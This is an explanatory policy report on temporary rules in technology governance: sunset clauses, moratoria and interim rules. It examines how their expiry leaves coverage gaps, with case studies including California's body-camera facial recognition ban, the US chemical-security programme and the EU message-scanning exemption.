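# Temporary rules in technology governance: how expiry leaves gaps and how to prevent them

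## What temporary rules are and how they leave gaps

A temporary rule is a law or regulation written to end on a set date, after a specified event, or when a permanent rule arrives. Legislatures have passed such laws for centuries. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen showed in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that by the mid-1770s most American colonial legislatures had standing committees to report on temporary laws that needed renewing. The Sedition Act of 1798 was in force only until 3 March 1801. Governments now often use temporary rules when a technology is new. Recent examples include a Californian ban on facial recognition in police body cameras and a European Union exemption that lets messaging services scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse.

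A temporary law ends if the legislature does nothing, while a permanent one continues. Gersen argues that this is the only difference between them. Passing any law takes time and bargaining, so a temporary rule can easily end before anyone has agreed on what should replace it. The US programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists ended this way on 28 July 2023, and three years later nothing had replaced it.

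### The basic terms

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In 1994, for example, the US Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years, then let the ban expire. A general sunset law is broader. In Texas, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun*, a commission reviews state agencies on a rotating schedule, and an agency closes automatically unless lawmakers vote to continue it.

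A moratorium is a temporary ban on an activity, or on regulating it, usually to allow time for study or for a permanent rule. For three years from 1 January 2020, California's body-camera law, AB 1215, banned police from running facial recognition on footage from cameras that officers wore or carried. Congress imposed a moratorium on regulation in 1998, when it temporarily stopped the states from taxing internet access. It later extended the moratorium.

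An interim rule takes effect at once and holds until a final one replaces it. In the United States the usual form is the interim final rule. The agency skips the normal step of publishing a proposal for comment, puts the rule into force, takes comments afterwards and announces that a final version will follow. The Small Business Administration used interim final rules for its pandemic loan scheme, the Paycheck Protection Program. Many interim rules have no end date, so instead of expiring too early they can stay in force too long. According to *The Good Cause Exemption* (2024), agencies often seem never to publish the final rule.

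A bridging measure is any temporary law, rule or ordinance that applies until a permanent one takes effect. The next measure, permanent or not, is the successor rule. The European Commission avoided a gap when it renewed its decisions allowing personal data to flow freely from the EU to the United Kingdom. In June 2025, with the decisions about to expire, it extended them by six months to finish studying a change in British law. It adopted the successors on 19 December, eight days before the extension ended (European Commission, *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow*, 2025). The new decisions also have a sunset clause and expire on 27 December 2031.

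A measure lapses when its term runs out and nobody renews it. The fallback law is whatever law then applies. A coverage gap is a period in which nothing equivalent covers the conduct, powers or protections that the measure covered, or that its drafters meant it to cover.

### Why governments use them for new technology

Officials most often justify temporary rules by saying that they do not yet know enough. The European Parliament's technology-assessment service, STOA (2018), recommended sunset clauses as a way to regulate under uncertainty because they force a revision after a set period. Ranchordás (2015) similarly argued that regulators who cannot make informed predictions about an innovation should consider rules that they can test and review. In 2023, after the Californian ban had lapsed, a bill called AB 1034 proposed to bring it back for ten years. The California Assembly Committee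 on Privacy and Consumer Protection applied similar reasoning when it cut the term to three years so that lawmakers could look again at a fast-moving technology. The committee's staff analysis, *AB 1034* (2023), cites a Purdue University dissertation in which error rates reached 100 percent when the person wearing the camera was moving. The dissertation suggests that better cameras and software might solve the problem. Yet the committee's staff wrote that the causes of the errors, moving officers and wide-angle lenses, were unlikely to change, which seems inconsistent with so short a term.

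An end date also helps a bill pass, because lawmakers who would vote against a permanent ban may accept one that they will revisit in a few years. AB 1215 reached the California Senate in 2019 as a permanent measure. The Senate amended it to end in 2027 and then moved the date up to 2023, according to the Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for limits on federal power. A date set by bargaining may not match when better evidence or a successor rule will be ready. In 2022, a bill to extend the ban indefinitely failed in the Senate, and the ban ended on schedule.

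Urgency is another factor. US agencies may skip the usual consultation if they find "good cause", meaning that consultation would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, found that agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 major interim final rules they issued without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. During the pandemic, agencies used some form of expedited procedure for 55 major rules. GAO did not judge whether the claims of urgency were sound, so these figures do not show how often agencies needed the exception.

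### What a lapse does to four kinds of measure

The effect of a lapse depends on what the measure was doing while it was in force.

| What the measure did | What a lapse does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | The conduct becomes free, unless another law also bars it | California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras (ended 1 January 2023) |
| Permitted conduct that another law restricts | The conduct becomes unlawful or legally doubtful | The EU exemption for scanning private messages (lapsed April 2026, restored July 2026) |
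| Gave an agency power to enforce duties | Any duties that remain have nobody to enforce them | The US chemical-plant security programme (lapsed July 2023) |
| Protected people from legal liability | People who relied on the protection are exposed | The US liability shield for sharing cyber-threat data (due to end 11 December 2026) |

Prohibitions are the simplest case, but one still has to check which laws apply after they expire. When California's ban ended, state law left police use of facial recognition largely unregulated, but several cities, including San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley, had their own bans. Whether an officer could use the technology after 1 January 2023 therefore depended partly on which city employed the officer.

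A temporary permission lifts a stricter law, which applies again when the permission ends. It may be unclear how strict that law is. After the EU exemption lapsed, heise online's *Chat control* reported that a Commission spokesperson said companies could no longer scan messages proactively, while an industry insider described the legal position as cloudy and scanning as not necessarily illegal. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue.

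The chemical programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, shows how hard it can be to tell whether a duty still exists once the power to enforce it has expired. The programme required high-risk plants to run security plans that met 18 performance standards, on matters such as fences, visitor checks and incident reports. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) approved the plans and inspected the sites. On the day of the lapse, CISA posted a notice telling about 3,300 plants that they were "no longer bound" by the regulation (reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice*, 2023). CISA's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* is more cautious, stating that the agency "cannot enforce compliance" at this time. A plant that is no longer bound has no duties under the programme, but one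 that is only free from enforcement might be held responsible for its conduct during the lapse if Congress revived the programme.

A voluntary scheme can replace an expired rule only where the people it covers can do the work themselves. After the programme lapsed, plant owners could keep their fences and cameras, and CISA urged them to. They could not keep checking staff against the government's terrorist watchlist, because no private company has access to it. Within weeks, the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) noted that CISA had closed the portal for these checks, and warned that expertise might decline in the agency and in industry. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) reported that CISA's staff on chemical work had fallen from 214 to 52 within a year, though the lapse may not explain all of that fall.

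Legal protections matter most to people who have already acted on them. US law protects companies that share data about cyber-attacks from certain lawsuits. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend this protection through 2035. A stopgap keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. If the protection lapses, a company that is thinking of sharing data on 12 December can decide not to. For data it shared years earlier, protection depends on whether the law has a transition clause, a provision that keeps existing orders, licences, cases or protections valid after the measure ends.

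Such clauses can create exceptions to the pattern in the table. Section 702, the US power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies, lapsed in June 2026. Companies still had to comply with collection requests or risk a fine of $250,000 a day, as a privacy advocate explained in WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*.

### Gaps at the start, in the middle and at the end

A lapse is the most visible way for a temporary measure to leave something uncovered, but gaps can open earlier.

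A gap can open at the start, when a government has announced a rule that does not yet bind anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1215 in October 2019, but its ban did not apply to the police until 1 January 2020, nearly three months later. US federal law generally requires at least 30 days between a rule's publication and its effect, and 60 days for a major rule, on top of the months that consultation takes. The interim final rule exists largely to close this gap. Sometimes a delayed start is deliberate. For risky technologies still in development, Ranchordás recommends sunrise clauses, which set out safety rules in advance and bring them into force later, so that innovators have time to adjust. In the meantime the conduct stays uncovered, and anyone who wants to act before the rule begins knows exactly how long they have.

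Gaps in the middle occur when a measure is in force but covers too little. AB 1215 applied only to cameras that officers wore or carried, and Security Today's *California Becomes Third State to Ban Facial Recognition Software* (2019) pointed out that police could still use facial recognition software with other cameras. The law did close one loophole by also barring officers from asking another agency or a private company to run the search for them, which officers in San Francisco may have done to get round the city's own ban. GAO reported in January 2021 that Congress had excluded some facilities from the chemical programme and that the exclusions left potential gaps. Gaps of this kind have no set date, and they remain if a legislature renews the measure unchanged.

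A temporary rule can lapse without a majority opposing it. The US House passed a two-year extension of the chemical programme by 409 votes to 1, but a motion to take it up failed in the Senate two days before the programme ended. Some gaps are short, such as the EU exemption's, which lasted from 3 April to 31 July 2026 according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *EU Failure on Child Safety*. Others, like the chemical programme's, have no end in sight.

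### When a lapse counts as a gap

People who opposed a measure may see its lapse as the law working as intended, because an end date means the measure stops unless its supporters win the argument for it again. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, wanted Section 702 to expire unless Congress added a warrant requirement, and it called the lapse a reprieve (EFF, 2026). On message scanning, the Commission complained of a protection gap, while Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, said the end of scanning was "not a setback".

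Disputes over expired rules can confuse the factual question of whether anything equivalent still applies with the question of whether anything should. Senator Rand Paul's case against renewing the chemical programme drew on both. He said that it burdened business and kept newcomers out, which is an argument against having such rules at all. He also said that much of it duplicated the work of other agencies, and if that were wholly true, its expiry would leave little gap. GAO's 2021 review gives him some support, since it found overlapping requirements in six of the eight other federal programmes it examined, but the overlap covered only certain facilities and some of the requirements. On the watchlist checks, later evidence goes against him. The officials and industry representatives interviewed for GAO's 2026 report called the loss of the checks a gap that poses substantial risks. GAO chose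 the interviewees and did not survey the whole industry, but they included companies that had borne the cost of the rules and still wanted the checks back.

How a rule lapses can also indicate whether anyone intended it to. The chemical programme ended without a Senate vote on its merits. The EU exemption ended after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to the Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). That looks like a deliberate choice, but earlier the same month the Parliament had backed a shorter extension. In both cases, a majority in at least one chamber had wanted some version of the rule to continue, but the rule expired by default. It is therefore safest to use "coverage gap" as a factual term and to argue separately about whether a particular gap is harmful.

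### The order of decisions

Anyone drafting or renewing a temporary measure faces these problems in a rough order. The first is whether the rule should expire at all. If it should, the next is the fallback law, meaning what the law becomes the day after expiry, because a drafter who does not know this cannot tell how much harm a lapse would do, or to whom. It makes sense to choose between a fixed end date and a condition, such as the adoption of a successor rule, only after settling the fallback law. Moratoria and interim local ordinances also need a plan for the work that has to happen while they run.

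The remaining decisions concern what happens when the rule expires. An older power may be able to keep the controls in force, as one did for US encryption exports after the statute behind them expired. A transition clause has to name the activity it protects. Someone also has to decide when work on renewal must begin, and whether a legislature that misses the date can close the gap by renewing the law retroactively, as if it had never lapsed.

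AI laws raise all of these questions and one more. Some of these laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. That threshold can become outdated while the law is still in force, opening a gap that no renewal date would bring to anyone's attention.

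## Deciding whether a rule should expire at all

Most laws have no end date, and a legislature can repeal a law it regrets. An expiry date is therefore justified only if it offers something that the power of repeal does not, and if the gain outweighs the risk of losing a good rule by default. Scholars disagree about whether expiry dates meet either condition.

### The case for expiry

Because a temporary law ends by default, its supporters rather than its opponents have to win the next vote. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that this helps the US Congress control powers that a president wants to keep. Since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*, Congress can take back a power only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If the power has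 an end date, a majority in either chamber can stop it by declining to renew it, and the executive has to explain why it still needs the power. Elbridge Gerry made much the same point in the First Congress's debate on import duties, arguing that without an end date the president or a single house could block repeal.

Gersen puts more weight on information. A legislature that must vote again in three years will know at least as much then as it does now, so two decisions are more likely than one to end in the right policy. The advantage depends on how likely the first decision was to be wrong. If legislators probably got it right, a second vote takes time and gives opponents another chance to end the rule, for little gain.

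An expiry date alone produces no new information about a rule, so a drafter who wants that information also needs to plan an evaluation. Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which apply for a limited time, often to a limited group, and end with an evaluation. New York took the experimental approach to cameras in courtrooms, authorising an experimental period in 1987 to examine their use.

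Expiry may also help when a new danger has frightened people. Recent and vivid risks tend to seem more likely than they are, and politicians under pressure will usually act. Gersen sees a temporary law as a way to act without making a long commitment while people are most alarmed. It doesn't correct their beliefs about the risk, but it allows time for those beliefs to settle. However, the public may have underestimated the danger before it struck, in which case the law passed after the scare is better than what came before, and the end date puts it at risk. Gersen concedes that there is little evidence on whether laws passed after a scare are generally good or bad.

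An older argument for expiry is that it forces review. In Federalist 26, Alexander Hamilton defended the constitutional rule that Congress may fund the army for no more than two years at a time. He argued that the limit would oblige members to debate whether to keep an army and vote on it in front of their constituents, and would give the opposition a regular occasion to warn the public. Such reviews have sometimes changed laws. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act in 2006, it added privacy protections, according to *Vermeule on Emergency Lawmaking*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

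An expiry date can also help a bill pass, which is why California's body-camera ban got one. Gersen reasons that a temporary law almost certainly takes less effort to enact than a permanent one, because its supporters leave part of the fight to a later legislature. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019) argue in *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* that legislators should not use temporary laws merely to overcome opposition. Their objection matters to drafters in practice because a date chosen only to win votes comes with no plan for learning anything, and the same opponents will still be there when the law expires.

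### The case against, and the replies

The most obvious drawback of an expiry date is uncertainty. A company that expects a rule to last three years may put off buying equipment that takes ten years to pay for itself. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams (2014) list "duplicative switching costs" among the drawbacks of temporary law, because people pay to adapt when the rule begins and may pay again when it ends. When Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law should expire after nineteen years, James Madison replied that each transition would bring lobbying and instability.

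Defenders of expiry can answer that permanent laws change too, and that the drawbacks of expiry depend on how long the law lasts. Gersen expects people affected by a ten-year law to treat it as permanent in its early years. *After the sunset* (2013) argues that a temporary law can also have effects after it expires. The chemical plants, for instance, could keep their fences and cameras after the federal programme ended. These arguments are weakest for a short-lived rule that requires expensive, specialised compliance.

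The second drawback is repeated lobbying. Suppose a law is worth *v* a year to an interest group, and the group values a benefit next year at a fraction δ of the same benefit today. A permanent law is then worth *v*/(1 − δ), while a three-year law is worth *v* + δ*v* + δ²*v*. With δ at 0.9 and *v* at 1, the permanent law is worth 10 and the three-year law 2.71. A rational group will pay less for the shorter law. But legislators can charge again for each renewal, and Gersen accepts that a series of short deals may bring them more than a single long one.

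US tax law suggests that legislators adopt end dates for reasons unrelated to learning. Kysar (2011) argues in *Lasting Legislation* that Congress uses temporary tax provisions heavily because their revenue cost appears low, which gives them an advantage under congressional rules. At the end of 2010, Congress renewed several of the most important temporary provisions.

Gersen replies that lobbyists often know things legislators do not, such as what compliance costs. If lobbyists must come back in three years, legislators can punish them for having misled anyone the first time. This is plausible if the truth comes out before renewal, but much less so if the industry still controls the data. Gersen also notes that interest groups spend less on attacking a law that will soon end anyway. On this analysis, it is uncertain whether temporary laws take more political effort overall.

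A third objection is that legislatures renew without reviewing. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed. Gersen reports that the laws quickly fell out of favour because the reviews took up agencies' and committees' time and seemed to achieve little. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi wrote in 1982 that the laws had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway. Kysar denies that sunsets tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Congress has repeatedly renewed its cyber-threat sharing law for short periods, which looks more like postponement than review.

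Lauenroth responds with the example of Section 702, a surveillance power whose renewals brought public debate in which the executive had to take part. Lauenroth contrasts it with the 2001 and 2002 authorisations to use military force, which had no end date and which Congress long failed to revise as circumstances changed. This is good evidence that an expiry date can force a debate on a prominent and contested power. But Section 702 has organised critics and a government determined to keep it, and most technical rules have neither.

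The objection to expiry dates that matters most here is that a rule can lapse by accident. Lauenroth accepts that Congress may fail to act in time, but treats this as an ordinary risk of democracy, outweighed by the benefits of debate and a better balance of power. This argument is strongest for powers that the government uses against people, because a lapse at least restores some liberty. It is much weaker for rules that protect people, such as the chemical-security programme, which ended even though the House had voted almost unanimously to extend it. Surveillance powers can lapse too, as Section 702 did in June 2026.

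Critics add that legislators may take less care over a law they think of as temporary, or accept harsher terms than they would in a permanent one. Ginsburg, Masur and McAdams list lower-quality law among the drawbacks, and Gersen concedes that better information will not help legislators who give a temporary measure little thought. Lauenroth replies that temporary laws and overreach are only correlated. This is a fair reply, since emergencies could produce both, but it leaves open whether the end date makes overreach worse.

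### What the statistics show

Three quantitative studies bear on these arguments. They examine different outcomes, so their results do not add up to a single verdict.

*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) describes a study of laws passed by the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Temporary laws rose from 3.49 percent of all legislation in the first Knesset, elected in 1949, to 15.41 percent in the nineteenth, elected in 2013. Most of the temporary laws in the study expired, contrary to the common belief that legislatures renew nearly everything. Bar-Siman-Tov concludes that the findings challenge the supposed link between temporary legislation and better regulation. However, the number of expired laws does not show how many had done their job and how many the Knesset should have kept.

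The main evidence for the claim that an end date, or sunset, helps a bill pass is Fagan and Bilgel (2015), *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, which covers the 110th US Congress of 2007–2008. Simply comparing bills with and without sunsets would mislead, because sponsors may add a sunset precisely when a bill is in trouble. Fagan and Bilgel therefore used the legislator's number of children, which they took to affect whether the legislator includes a sunset but to have no other bearing on the bill's chances. They estimated the average effect of a sunset on passage at 60 percent across all bills and about 20 percent for the bills that had one.

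The smaller figure is more useful because it concerns bills whose sponsors did choose an end date. Both figures are reliable only if the number of children has no other connection with passage. That is doubtful, because legislators with large families may differ in age, seniority or party, which could also affect whether their bills pass. The study also covers only one Congress, and a bill that passes more easily is not necessarily a better law.

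Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt studied American state sunset laws in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics* in 2025, using about sixty years of data on state output. Their main method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in output per person between states that adopted a sunset law and states that did not, assuming the two groups would otherwise have followed parallel paths. In a summary for the Archbridge Institute, Quandt reports that adoption was associated with real GDP per person about 27 percent higher within ten years, or roughly $9,000. But the description of the paper's replication data, Quandt and Jones (2026), in *An Iridescent Sunset*, gives 59.8 percent and $14,000.

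Even the lower figure is hard to attribute to reviewing agencies. A gain of 27 percent over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which is more than the normal long-run growth rate of US output per person. When the researchers left out states that were poor matches, the average effect became meaningfully smaller, and some groups of adopting states showed negative effects. They also used synthetic control, which compares each adopting state with a weighted average of other states chosen to match it before adoption. With that method, only Tennessee showed a robust effect, a gain of about $3,000 per person.

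Tennessee's sunset law is unusually strict. According to Quandt and Jones's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?* (Cicero Institute), new administrative rules there expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive. Data from a single state cannot separate the effect of its sunset law from everything else that happened there after it adopted the law in 1991. Quandt and Jones also note that earlier studies found no improvement in efficiency, and no difference in spending between states with more sunset provisions and states with fewer.

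Quandt is chief economist of the Cicero Institute, which campaigns for sunset laws. The institute's *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024) also argues that people harmed by a rule should be able to challenge it in court if its costs exceed its benefits. The researchers have published their data and code, so others can test the estimates. Until someone does, the study gives modest support to the idea that strict reviews clear out a backlog once. It offers little reason to expect lasting growth, and the harm from one safety rule that lapsed by mistake would hardly show up in GDP figures.

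### What came of Executive Order 14270

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14270, which directed ten agencies and sub-agencies that regulate energy to put expiry dates on their rules. According to Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Long-Standing Texas Act* (2025), each had to attach a "Conditional Sunset Date" to its existing rules under certain statutes. Those rules would end after one year unless the agency invited public comment and then extended them, for up to five years at a time. New rules would get a sunset date at most five years away. The order exempted permitting systems authorised by statute, and applied only as far as other law allowed. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America’s Energy Regulations* (2025), any rule without an extension would expire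 by 30 September 2026.

In practice, change was slower and much smaller in scale. Agencies were supposed to have their sunset rules in force by 30 September 2025. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, published its rule that October, as *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled Zero-Based Budgeting to Unleash American Energy* (2025). The rule took effect on 5 December and set end dates for 53 regulations. Calabresi's complaint about the 1970s laws fits it well. Seventeen of the 53 regulations concerned parts of a gas-pricing law that Congress had already repealed, and another had mattered only between 2003 and 2005. FERC left out the rules it needed to meet its legal duty to ensure reliable, safe and affordable energy. In the view of the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FERC Final Rules to Sunset Certain Energy Regulations* (2025),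 the list included none of the agency's more significant regulations.

FERC used a direct final rule, a shortcut for uncontroversial changes. Such a rule takes effect without a second round of consultation unless somebody files a significant adverse comment, in which case the agency withdraws the disputed part. FERC received one such comment, about voluntary standards for smart electricity grids, and removed the end date for that regulation. The other 52 regulations were due to expire on 5 December 2026 unless FERC extended them.

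The Nuclear Regulatory Commission followed the same procedure, and its rule took effect on 8 January 2026, with the first expiries due a year later. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* reports that the commission received significant objections to ending its requirement that reactor designers assess the impact of an aircraft, and withdrew that part of the rule. The Environmental Protection Agency sent its rule to the White House for review in November 2025, almost two months after the deadline, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *EPA Sends Sunset Final Rule to OMB* (2025).

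The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (May 2026) proposed end dates for rules that included procedures for research misconduct, protections for contractors' employees and penalties for breaches of classified information. The department withdrew the direct final rule on 9 July after adverse comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). One commenter objected that the rules would expire even if the department never held the consultations it had promised. An identical proposal remained open, and the department gave no date for a decision.

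The order used the same device as a legislative sunset, but it gave control to agencies instead of the legislature. A legislature that lets a statute expire is declining to renew its own law. Under the order, an agency could end a regulation by doing nothing, although it would normally have to consult the public and give reasons. Texas reviews its agencies about every twelve years. Each agency evaluates itself, then commission staff analyze it independently and the commission holds public hearings. The order set a deadline, but Jones Day points out that it created no equivalent body to do the review. The expiry dates that survived were mostly on rules that nobody had reason to defend.

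### When an expiry date is worth its risk

A drafter can use rough numbers to compare the risk of keeping a bad rule with the risk of losing a good one. Suppose a rule has a one in five chance of proving wrong, and a legislature would leave a wrong permanent rule in force half the time. If legislators always let wrong rules expire, then in ten cases out of a hundred an expiry date removes a bad rule that would otherwise have stayed. If a sound rule also has a one in ten chance of lapsing by accident, a good rule is lost in eight cases out of a hundred. These rates are close, so the decision depends on which mistake does more harm. A needless extension may do more harm when the rule is a power to search people's messages, and a gap may do more harm when it is a safety rule or a legal protection.

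The numbers are only guesses, but they show which facts to look for. Expiry is more attractive when:

- the legislature is genuinely unsure about the rule, and the doubt is of a kind that evidence could settle within the term;
- a named body has the money, access and duty to collect that evidence before the vote;
- repeal would be difficult, for example because a president or a regulated industry could block it;
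- the people who must comply can recover their costs before the rule ends;
- the law that applies after a lapse is tolerable, or someone with influence over the calendar has a strong reason to secure renewal.

The proposed three-year revival of California's body-camera ban did badly on the first of these, because the committee's staff expected the causes of the errors to persist.

If the aim is only to make officials reconsider a rule, the law can require a review without making the rule expire. US telecommunications law requires the Federal Communications Commission to review its rules for telecoms providers in every even-numbered year, and to repeal or change those that competition has made unnecessary. If the commission misses a review, the rules stay in force. The weakness is that an agency can review its rules and keep them all. Manns (2025), in *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets*,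 proposes putting more pressure on agencies by linking sunsets to routine checks of a rule's actual costs and benefits, starting with a pilot study.

Advocates of strict sunsets want expiry to be a threat that agencies take seriously. In the Archbridge Institute summary, Quandt recommends requiring a vote for every renewal and avoiding automatic extensions. That may well get rid of obsolete licensing boards. But when people depend on a rule for safety, automatic extension is the main safeguard against an accidental gap, so anyone who rules it out should have a good answer for what happens the day after the rule expires.

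## Working out what the law becomes the day after expiry

A drafter can answer that question before the legislature votes, by going through the measure provision by provision and asking what would apply if the text disappeared overnight. The work has three steps:

1. List everything the measure allows, forbids, empowers somebody to do, or protects. A single article may do more than one of these things.
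2. Find the fallback law for each entry. Start with the general rule from which the measure departs, then check national or local law, and any law due to take effect before the end date.
3. Ask who must change their behaviour to comply with the fallback law, and then ask separately who will. Legal texts answer the first question. For the second, look at what people have announced, what they did last time and what they risk by carrying on.

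The EU exemption for message scanning is a good test case because Europe has been without it twice. The first gap, before the exemption existed, ran from 21 December 2020 to early August 2021. The second ran from 3 April 2026, when the exemption lapsed, to 31 July. The law was much the same in both gaps, but the companies behaved differently.

### What the exemption did

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of messages and of traffic data, such as who wrote to whom and when. The exemption suspended two of the directive's articles for providers of webmail, messaging and internet calls that chose to look for child sexual abuse. Providers mostly use hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image or video with those of known abuse material. Some also use classifiers, AI tools that flag new images or signs of grooming, in which an adult approaches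 a child for sexual purposes.

The exemption lifted only one of two legal barriers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs all personal data, still applied, so each provider needed a legal ground under it for scanning. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo filed reports for 2023 and 2024. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), they variously relied on protecting someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest and their own legitimate interests.

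| What the exemption did | What applied after it lapsed | Who felt the change |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed providers to scan private messages for child sexual abuse | The ePrivacy confidentiality rules, unless national law made an exception | Providers that scanned private messages |
| Limited the scanning, for example by requiring a person to confirm new material before the provider reported it | The GDPR's general limits only | Users of any service that kept scanning |
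| Gave authorities yearly reports from providers and statistics from governments | The authorities' ordinary GDPR powers, with no regular reports | Regulators, and anyone trying to evaluate the scanning |
| Protected users through a complaints procedure at the provider | The right to go to court, which exists without the exemption | Users whose accounts a provider had wrongly blocked |

The limits on scanning were conditions for using the exemption, so they expired with it. A company that kept scanning on some other legal basis no longer had to publish its error rates. It also didn't need to have a person check new material before reporting it, unless the GDPR required that.

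### Finding the fallback law

When a temporary measure expires, the permanent law then in force applies, and it may differ from the law when the activity began. Companies had scanned messages for years before 2020, while messaging and webmail fell outside the ePrivacy Directive and only the GDPR governed the practice. A directive adopted in December 2018 widened the definition of an electronic communications service, so the ePrivacy rules covered messaging too from 21 December 2020. Lawmakers had two years to provide an exemption for scanning, but did so more than seven months late.

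When the exemption lapsed in 2026, therefore, the law returned to the strict position of early 2021, not the lenient one of 2019. In the text restoring the exemption, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), lawmakers wrote that providers "can no longer rely on" the GDPR alone to scan messages.

The directive lets each member state restrict confidentiality to prevent or prosecute crime, so scanning could stay legal in a state that had passed such a law. The lawmakers noted that not all states had done so and that the rest were unlikely to act in time. A provider operating across the EU might therefore have to check the law in 27 countries.

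Even with the sources in hand, organisations disagreed about what the fallback law required. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives companies' reports of abuse and passes them to police, described it as a prohibition. The EPP Group, the largest in the European Parliament, likewise described platforms as "legally barred" from voluntarily flagging abuse material in *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and helps to remove such material, holds that EU law does not explicitly prohibit detection without the exemption but leaves companies unsure whether they may do it.

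According to Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, the companies relied on other legal bases, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their terms of service. Neither looks strong for private messages. The Digital Services Act leaves the ePrivacy Directive in force. The directive allows monitoring with the consent of the users concerned, but it is doubtful that accepting standard terms counts as consent to having one's messages scanned. The strict reading is stronger, but a court could still disagree because the lawmakers' statement appears in a recital, an explanatory passage that is not binding by itself.

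The Commission gave companies little help. One of its spokespeople said that proactive scanning was no longer allowed, but when journalists asked on 7 April whether four companies could legally carry on, the Commission declined to comment, as Manaud reported in *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue to voluntarily*. A drafter can avoid some of this confusion by requiring a named authority to publish its reading of the fallback law some months before the measure ends, while there is still time to correct the law.

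### Who had to stop, and who did

On the strict reading, every provider that scanned private messages had to stop on the same day unless national law allowed it to continue. This affected fewer providers than the public debate suggested. As CyberInsider pointed out, the exemption never covered public posts or cloud storage, which companies can scan on other legal grounds. Services such as WhatsApp and Signal already had little to scan, because their end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message.

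In the first gap, Facebook, now Meta, turned off its scanning of private messages in the EU, while Google and Microsoft said they would continue. In the second, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced on 4 April 2026 that they would keep scanning. They criticised the EU for an "irresponsible failure" to give them legal certainty.

Meta's change of course probably affected the number of reports more than anything the other companies did. According to the European Commission, Meta identified 3.6 million items of abuse material concerning EU users in 2023, while Microsoft identified about 9,000, Google 1,558 and LinkedIn two. If the proportions were at all similar in 2020, Meta's decision could account for most of any fall in reports.

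It is harder to say why Meta acted differently the second time. The Digital Services Act did not exist in 2020, so the companies had one more argument in 2026, however weak. They may also have judged that no regulator would want to punish them for looking for child abuse while EU lawmakers were still negotiating the terms for doing so. Neither explanation necessarily applies to a smaller firm that cannot afford a long dispute with a regulator. The day before the lapse, the law firm Freshfields warned clients in *An Uncertain Path Forward* (2026) that some providers might reduce or suspend detection.

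A drafter therefore needs separate evidence for a gap in the law and for a change in conduct. In 2026 every provider lost the exemption's legal protection at once, but the largest source of reports said it would carry on as before. Companies can also change their conduct outside the territory where the law lapsed. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, argued in *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere* that EU data rules might lead companies to limit detection elsewhere in the world when EU users are involved.

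### What the counts of reports can show

Reports to NCMEC are the main evidence of what happened in each gap. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* (2026) records a fall of about 58 percent in reports concerning the EU from December 2020 until the exemption took effect. The Internet Watch Foundation and Freshfields give the same percentage but say the fall took just 18 weeks, a little over half the length of the gap. The figure could be right for only one of these periods, so anyone quoting it should give the dates.

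A more basic weakness of before-and-after counts is that they can change a great deal while the law stays the same. The number of images, videos and other files in NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell by almost half, from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024, although the exemption was in force throughout. Wider use of encryption may explain part of that fall. Over the same two years, reports of grooming rose from about 7,700 to 106,000. Whether reporting appears to have fallen or risen therefore depends on which count is used.

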